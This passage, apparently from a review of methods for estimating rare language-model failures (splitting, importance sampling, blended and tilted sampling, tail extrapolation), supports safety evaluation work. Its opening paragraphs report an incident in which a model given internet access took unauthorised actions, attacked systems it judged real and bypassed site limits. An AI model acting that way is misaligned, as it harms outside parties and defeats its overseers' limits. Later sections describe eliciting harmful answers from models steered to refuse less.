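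A failure that is rare overall may be common in particular circumstances. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a task that the UK AI Security Institute gave to Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. The model took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs (21%), so plain counting gives a relative error of about 30%. For failures like this, the difficult part is estimating how often such a task arises, so splitting over tasks may be more useful than splitting over the steps of one run.

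### Copying and resuming a run

The model's side of a run is fairly easy to copy. A language model usually chooses its next token based on the text so far, so a saved transcript is enough to start several continuations. Anthropic did something similar when it edited the transcript of one of the four incidents to give stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 attacked them even though it recognised that real harm was now more likely.

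The environment is harder to copy. If the agent works inside a virtual machine, software can save the files and running programs and restore them for each copy. A live website can't be restored this way, so if 100 copies of a run each submitted the police form, the department would receive 100 false tips. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, which makes it harder to run such tests at all.

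Simulated websites would solve the copying problem but change the reference distribution π. The failure probability would then apply to an agent on simulated sites, and an agent that recognises a simulation may behave differently. Replaying recorded pages works only until a copy does something that nobody recorded, and splitting is meant to find unusual actions.

If runs can be resumed, a learned predictor could stand in for the ideal score. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) studies how to predict from a partial run whether a web agent will fail at its task. It also cites methods that turn the model's token-level confidence into a probability of task failure. These predictions have the same form as the ideal score, but they concern ordinary task failures, which are common enough to provide training examples. A predictor trained on those failures may not respond to an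 agent that completes its task by breaking a rule.

Such a predictor would be less dangerous here than a surrogate with a hard cutoff, because the true system would still determine which runs fail. The predictor's errors wouldn't bias the estimate as long as every failure received the top score. They could still cause apparent bias, so it would be worth repeating the estimate with a different predictor.

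As of late 2026, no one seems to have published work that applies splitting to complete agent runs. Wang and colleagues come close with their multi-turn attacks, but they estimate the rate at each turn and don't branch the conversations. Yang and colleagues worry that a billion people may soon run agents continuously, so that even a one-in-a-billion failure would happen often. They use importance sampling on the possible continuations of a fixed prompt. This requires no score for unfinished runs, but the proposal distribution must reach all the important ways of failing.

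## Estimating the tail of a language model without an error bound

Importance sampling needs a proposal distribution that produces failures and a way to compute the weights, but no intermediate levels. It suits language models well because they compute a probability for every possible next token, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate exactly how likely a given answer was. Some recent methods use this to estimate small probabilities without a surrogate score. Others measure the failure rate where failures are common and extrapolate to where they are rare. All of these methods rely on an assumption instead of a certified error bound.

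### Rare tokens from random prompts

Much of this work builds on a benchmark that Wu and Hilton published in 2024, in which the task is to estimate how often a random prompt makes a small transformer rank a given target token highest. They tried two forms of importance sampling over prompts. One uses gradients to find the tokens that tend to raise the target's logit at each position, and samples those tokens more often. The other runs a Markov chain that edits prompts and favours edits that raise the logit.

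These estimates are unbiased in principle, but when Parulekar and Liu reran the benchmark in 2026, both methods often found no prompt that produced the rarest tokens, so they estimated zero. Gradients are a poor guide here because they describe the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large change.

In the original comparison, importance sampling had performed best. Wu and Hilton's error measure was infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first passed every estimate x through a curve, axᶜ + b, fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew. The constant b turns a zero into a small positive number. This is harmless when comparing methods on a benchmark, but an auditor couldn't fit the curve, because doing so requires the true probabilities that the audit is meant to find.

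Wu and Hilton's other main method, quadratic logit decomposition, avoids estimates of zero by recombining activations. It records the final activations for n random prompts and rescales them to make their coordinates uncorrelated. It then splits each activation into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. Pairing every target part with every remainder gives n² artificial activations, and the estimate is the fraction of these for which the target token has the highest logit. The benchmark's limit of 65,536 prompts gives about 4.3 billion pairs, so the method can return nonzero estimates as low as 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

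The pairing treats the two parts as independent, but rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose the model outputs the target token only when that token's logit is unusually high and the competing tokens' logits are unusually low, and each of these happens for one prompt in 1,000. If the two were independent, both would happen for one prompt in a million. If prompts that raise the target's logit also tend to raise the competing logits, the true probability might be one in ten million, and the estimate would be ten times too high. The opposite association would make the estimate too low. Parulekar and Liu found mostly overestimates, which were largest for the rarest tokens.

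### A less safe model as the proposal

Angell and colleagues tested whole answers rather than single tokens. They repeatedly sampled answers to 313 harmful requests from Llama-3.1-8B and four other models. A judge model graded each answer on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted any answer graded 0.75 or higher as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful deterministic answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
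|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at small sample sizes, but to more of them after about 1,000 answers per request. Even with 10,000 answers per request, Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer to 82% of requests, but by the rule of three, the probability of a harmful answer to each of these could still be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁴.

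To estimate such probabilities with fewer answers, the researchers built a less safe version of each model by adjusting its internal activations so that it refused less often. They drew answers from this version, used the judge to identify the harmful ones, and weighted each answer by the usual importance sampling ratio, π(x)/q(x).

Adjusting the model more strongly produces more harmful answers, but the original model might hardly ever give those answers, in which case their weights would be close to zero. Angell and colleagues therefore tried many settings on a tenth of the requests and chose the one that gave the highest probability to the harmful answers found, after reweighting. They used this one proposal for every request. Any kind of harmful answer that none of the candidates produced had no influence on the choice.

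With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling with 10,000. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling. It could estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers, while 500 plain samples would most likely contain no such failure. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in reply to harmless questions, with the largest gains where the behaviour was rarest, but that test used only 20 questions for each behaviour.

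The reference values limit what the comparison can establish. With 10,000 sampled answers, a probability of 10⁻³ gives about ten harmful answers, so the reference value has a relative error of about 32%. A probability of 10⁻⁴ gives about one. Angell and colleagues also left out every request whose reference value was zero, so the comparison can't detect overestimates on those requests. This exclusion can also make accurate estimates look too low. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ has a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in the reference sample. If it does, the reference value is at least 10⁻⁴, which is at least ten times the correct estimate.

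A separate check supports the high estimates. For 100 of the requests, the researchers took the rewording with the highest estimated risk and sampled 100 answers directly from the original model. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of these rewordings, compared with 11% of the original requests. No similar check exists for the low estimates, one of which was 5 × 10⁻¹². Such a low value shows that the harmful answers in the sample are extremely unlikely under the original model, but harmful answers outside the sample could be more likely.

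The method estimates the probability that the judge marks an answer as harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, that probability can't fall much below 10⁻⁴, however safe the model is. For very rare failures, the judge's error rate may therefore matter more than the sampling error.

### Why domination is checkable here

Checking domination for a language model requires only the sampling rules of the model and the proposal, whereas checking it for a surrogate with a hard cutoff requires an error bound. A model that samples from its full token distribution gives every token a positive probability. If the proposal does too, it can produce any answer, so the check doesn't require knowing which answers are harmful.

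The sampling rule can cause domination to fail. Many deployed systems discard all but the most likely tokens at each step. If the proposal discards a token that the original model keeps, the proposal can never produce the answers that use that token at that step.

Testers can also do a spot check with a harmful answer found by some other means, because they can compute its probability under both models. A weight of a million would mean that the original model is a million times more likely than the proposal to give that answer, which would be a clear warning. A small weight is reassuring only about that answer and others like it.

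We can still infer little from domination about how often a failure will turn up, because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the original model gives each of 200 tokens 1.1 times the probability that the proposal gives it, the weight is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. Angell and colleagues limit this growth by using the less safe model for only the first part of an answer and the original model for the rest. The later tokens then have a ratio of 1, so only the first part affects the weight. They suggest extending the method to conversations with a simulated user, where the ratios from every turn would multiply and the problem would grow again.

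The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common way to monitor weights. It gives the number of equally weighted draws that would be about as informative as the sample. Yang and colleagues track it for the whole sample and for the draws that show the rare event. It reveals when a few large weights dominate, but it can't detect kinds of failure that never appeared in the sample. If a sample contains 5,000 timeouts of equal weight and no wrong answers, the effective sample size among its failures is 5,000, the best possible value.

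### Mixing in the original model

The usual safeguard is to draw some answers from the original model π. If each draw comes from π with probability 10% and from the less safe version q otherwise, the proposal is 0.9q + 0.1π. This is at least a tenth of π everywhere, so no importance weight can exceed 10. The variance is therefore at most about ten times that of plain sampling with the same number of draws, however bad q is.

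However, the mixture needs ten times as many draws as plain sampling, on average, to find a failure that q misses. The system in the earlier example times out with probability 10⁻⁷ and gives a wrong answer with probability 9 × 10⁻⁷. If q produces many timeouts but practically no wrong answers, each draw from the mixture is a wrong answer with probability 0.1 × 9 × 10⁻⁷, or 9 × 10⁻⁸. The first wrong answer then appears after about 11 million draws on average, compared with 1.1 million for plain sampling.

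With 10,000 draws, more than 99.9% of runs contain no wrong answer and give an estimate of about 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the true value. In the remaining runs, a single wrong answer with a weight of 10 adds 0.001 to the estimate, a thousand times the true probability. This is another case of apparent bias, in which a theoretically unbiased estimate looks biased because almost every run misses the region. Raising the original model's share to 50% would reduce the wait to about 2.2 million draws, still twice that of plain sampling.

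Angell and colleagues mix the two models at every token instead of once per answer, which gives weaker protection. Suppose q assigns almost no probability to three of the tokens in an answer and matches the original model on the rest. If the original model has a 10% share of the mixture at each token, the answer's weight is about 10³ = 1,000. If every wrong answer were like this, the first would appear after about 1.1 billion draws. The mixture still satisfies domination, but the largest possible weight grows with the length of the answer.

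### Extrapolating from a less safe version

A less safe model can also help without importance weights. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that rarely refuses. They measure how often the blended model complies with a harmful request as they gradually increase the original's share. Below a compliance rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly linearly as that share grows, and they extend the line to estimate the rate for the unblended original.

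Suppose the blend complies 30% of the time when the original model's share is 0.5 and 3% of the time when it is 0.7. The rate then falls tenfold for each 0.2 increase in share, so the line predicts a rate of about 0.1% for the original model, where the share is 1.

The test used requests that the original model had not complied with in 100 attempts. The method had to distinguish the requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never complied with. It matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers. However, the test measured only whether the predictions ranked the requests correctly, so predictions a thousand times too high for every request would have received the same score.

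The method also beat importance sampling, but the version tested drew answers directly from the less safe model, without the tuning, mixing or switching that Angell and colleagues used. The result therefore doesn't show which of the two approaches is better.

The straight line is an empirical pattern, which Pernice and Aranguri say may break in other settings. With 100 answers per blend, the lowest nonzero rate they can observe is 1%, so predicting a rate of 10⁻⁵ means extending the line by at least three orders of magnitude. The line also describes only failures that the less safe version makes more common. If a model sometimes misreads a harmful request as harmless, weakening its tendency to refuse may not change how often that happens. Such failures would go unnoticed at the high failure rates used to fit the line, but they could account for most of the original model's failures.

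### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A developer usually cares about all the queries that users will send, not one fixed request. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability varies greatly between queries, and a few queries often account for most of the danger. The paper uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger deployment.

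The forecast comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. If the scores have a Gumbel tail, a standard shape for extremes, the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above ψ falls linearly as ψ rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

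Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log₁₀ p by a fixed factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest query. Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 1,000. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds. The forecast for the riskiest query in 10,000 is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and for the riskiest in 100,000 it is 1.7%.

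The forecasts can also give the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries receives one answer, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This chance can be high even if no single query is very risky.

In the main test, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a separate test on choosing between models for automated attacks, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and this bias grew the further they extrapolated.

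These tests mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. A real harmful answer can take many forms, and estimating its probability requires repeated sampling. In a smaller test that sampled 100 to 500 answers per query, the average error was a factor of about 1.5, but samples of that size can't measure risks much below 1%. Angell and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed sentence with their own estimates.

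The main assumption is that the ten riskiest queries in the test belong to the same smooth tail as the riskiest in deployment. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that always causes a failure. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, and the other queries provide no evidence of them. In that case, the forecast would be too low, for the same reason that a surrogate misses a kind of failure absent from its training data.

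Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude but expect them to extend to billions of queries. Forecasting that far from a test of 1,000 queries means extrapolating over at least six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked that the trend stays linear over that range. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which they acknowledge may not hold when attackers adapt.

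Angell and colleagues made a more cautious prediction, without assuming a tail shape. They estimated the risk of 7,725 reworded requests, used 30% of them to measure how often the risk exceeds a threshold, and predicted the highest risk among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the random split probably put rewordings of the same request in both groups. Without a tail shape, the method also can't predict a risk higher than the highest in the 30% sample.

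### Sampling tilted answers

Dorman and Gillman tilt the distribution of answers towards the rare event by multiplying the probability of each answer x by e^(bφ(x)), where φ measures some property of the answer and b sets the strength of the tilt. They need neither a separate proposal model nor an assumption about the tail. Adaptive reduced tempering uses the same idea, but with a surrogate in place of the true property.

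They studied an eight-million-parameter model trained on children's stories and asked how often it writes text that is hard to read. Their φ was a standard readability formula based on word and sentence length. A Markov chain produces the tilted samples. At each step, it cuts the current story at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. It always accepts an ending that raises φ, and accepts one that lowers φ by d with probability e^(−bd). At b = 1, it accepts a drop of two reading grades about 14% of the time.

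The chain runs at ten increasing values of b, and at another ten in the opposite direction to cover unusually simple text. A statistical method from computational chemistry then combines all the samples as if they had come from one large mixture and gives each a weight. About 3% of the mixture is ordinary stories from the untilted model, and this share keeps every weight below about 35.

With the same number of generated tokens, about 400 million, plain sampling produced 4.2 million stories, with few or none in the far tail. The tilted samples reached probability densities several orders of magnitude lower, but the estimates there are rough. Dorman and Gillman found that some of them differed by almost their own size from estimates made with half as many steps. They think these values probably have the right order of magnitude.

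They also discarded samples from values of b at which separate chains disagreed. This detects chains that haven't converged, but not a region that none of them has entered. The researchers also had to cap the readability score at 15, because chains got stuck on some stories that had both an extreme score and a high probability under the model, rejecting almost every move away from them. One such story repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times. The training data contained nothing like it, so one could hardly have predicted this kind of failure from ordinary hard-to-read stories.

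The method needs only completions from the model, so outside researchers could use it on a commercial system that lets them have the model continue a given text. Like splitting, it needs a property that changes gradually, and Dorman and Gillman recommend building a smooth substitute when there is no such property.

The choice of substitute matters in related methods too. Liu and colleagues use weighted ensemble sampling, a relative of splitting, and group partial answers by the model's internal representations. The method copies promising partial answers and merges unpromising ones while keeping track of their probabilities. In one test, where plain sampling gave a probability of 9.06 × 10⁻⁵, grouping by the first layer's representations of all tokens gave an average estimate 11% off, while one grouping based on the third layer's final token was 45% off. A competing method that steers partial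 answers towards the event was 70% off on average and returned zero in 7.5% of runs. RARETRAP, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), applies rising levels to random prompts paired with their answers, ranked by a severity score.

### How the methods compare

The table gives the smallest probability for which each method had a reference value. That value often rests on only a few observed failures, so the table shows how small a probability anyone could check each method against, not how small a probability the method could estimate accurately. The table includes GA-AMLS, the splitting method for activations, and the structural estimate for networks with random weights.

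| Method | What is random | Quantity estimated | Main assumption | Likely error | Smallest probability checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over prompts (Wu and Hilton) | Prompt | How often one token ranks highest | The search reaches all important triggering prompts | Too low, often zero | 10⁻⁹ |
| Quadratic logit decomposition (Wu and Hilton) | Prompt | How often one token ranks highest | Parts of the activation are independent | Too high, most of all for the rarest tokens | 10⁻⁹ |
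| GA-AMLS (Parulekar and Liu) | Prompt | How often one token ranks highest | The fitted activation distribution has the right tails | Either way, sometimes far too low | 10⁻⁹ |
| Structural estimate (Wu and colleagues) | Normally distributed input | How often a neuron exceeds a threshold | The weights are random | Either way | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Less safe proposal (Angell and colleagues) | Answer | How often a judge marks an answer as harmful | The proposal often produces every important kind of harmful answer | Too low if it misses a kind | 10⁻⁴ |
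| Blended models (Pernice and Aranguri) | Answer | How often the model complies with a harmful request | The logarithm of the rate follows a straight line | Too low for failures the less safe version doesn't amplify | 10⁻⁵, ranking only |
| Tail extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Query and answer | Highest risk among many queries, or chance of any failure | The ten riskiest test queries show the shape of the tail | Slightly too high, but too low for new kinds of query | About one query in 10⁵ |
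| Tilted answers (Dorman and Gillman) | Answer | How often a measured property is extreme | The chains visit every important region | Too low if they miss a region | About 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Answer | How often a rare event occurs in a continuation | The grouping tracks progress towards the event | Too low in most runs if the grouping is poor | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
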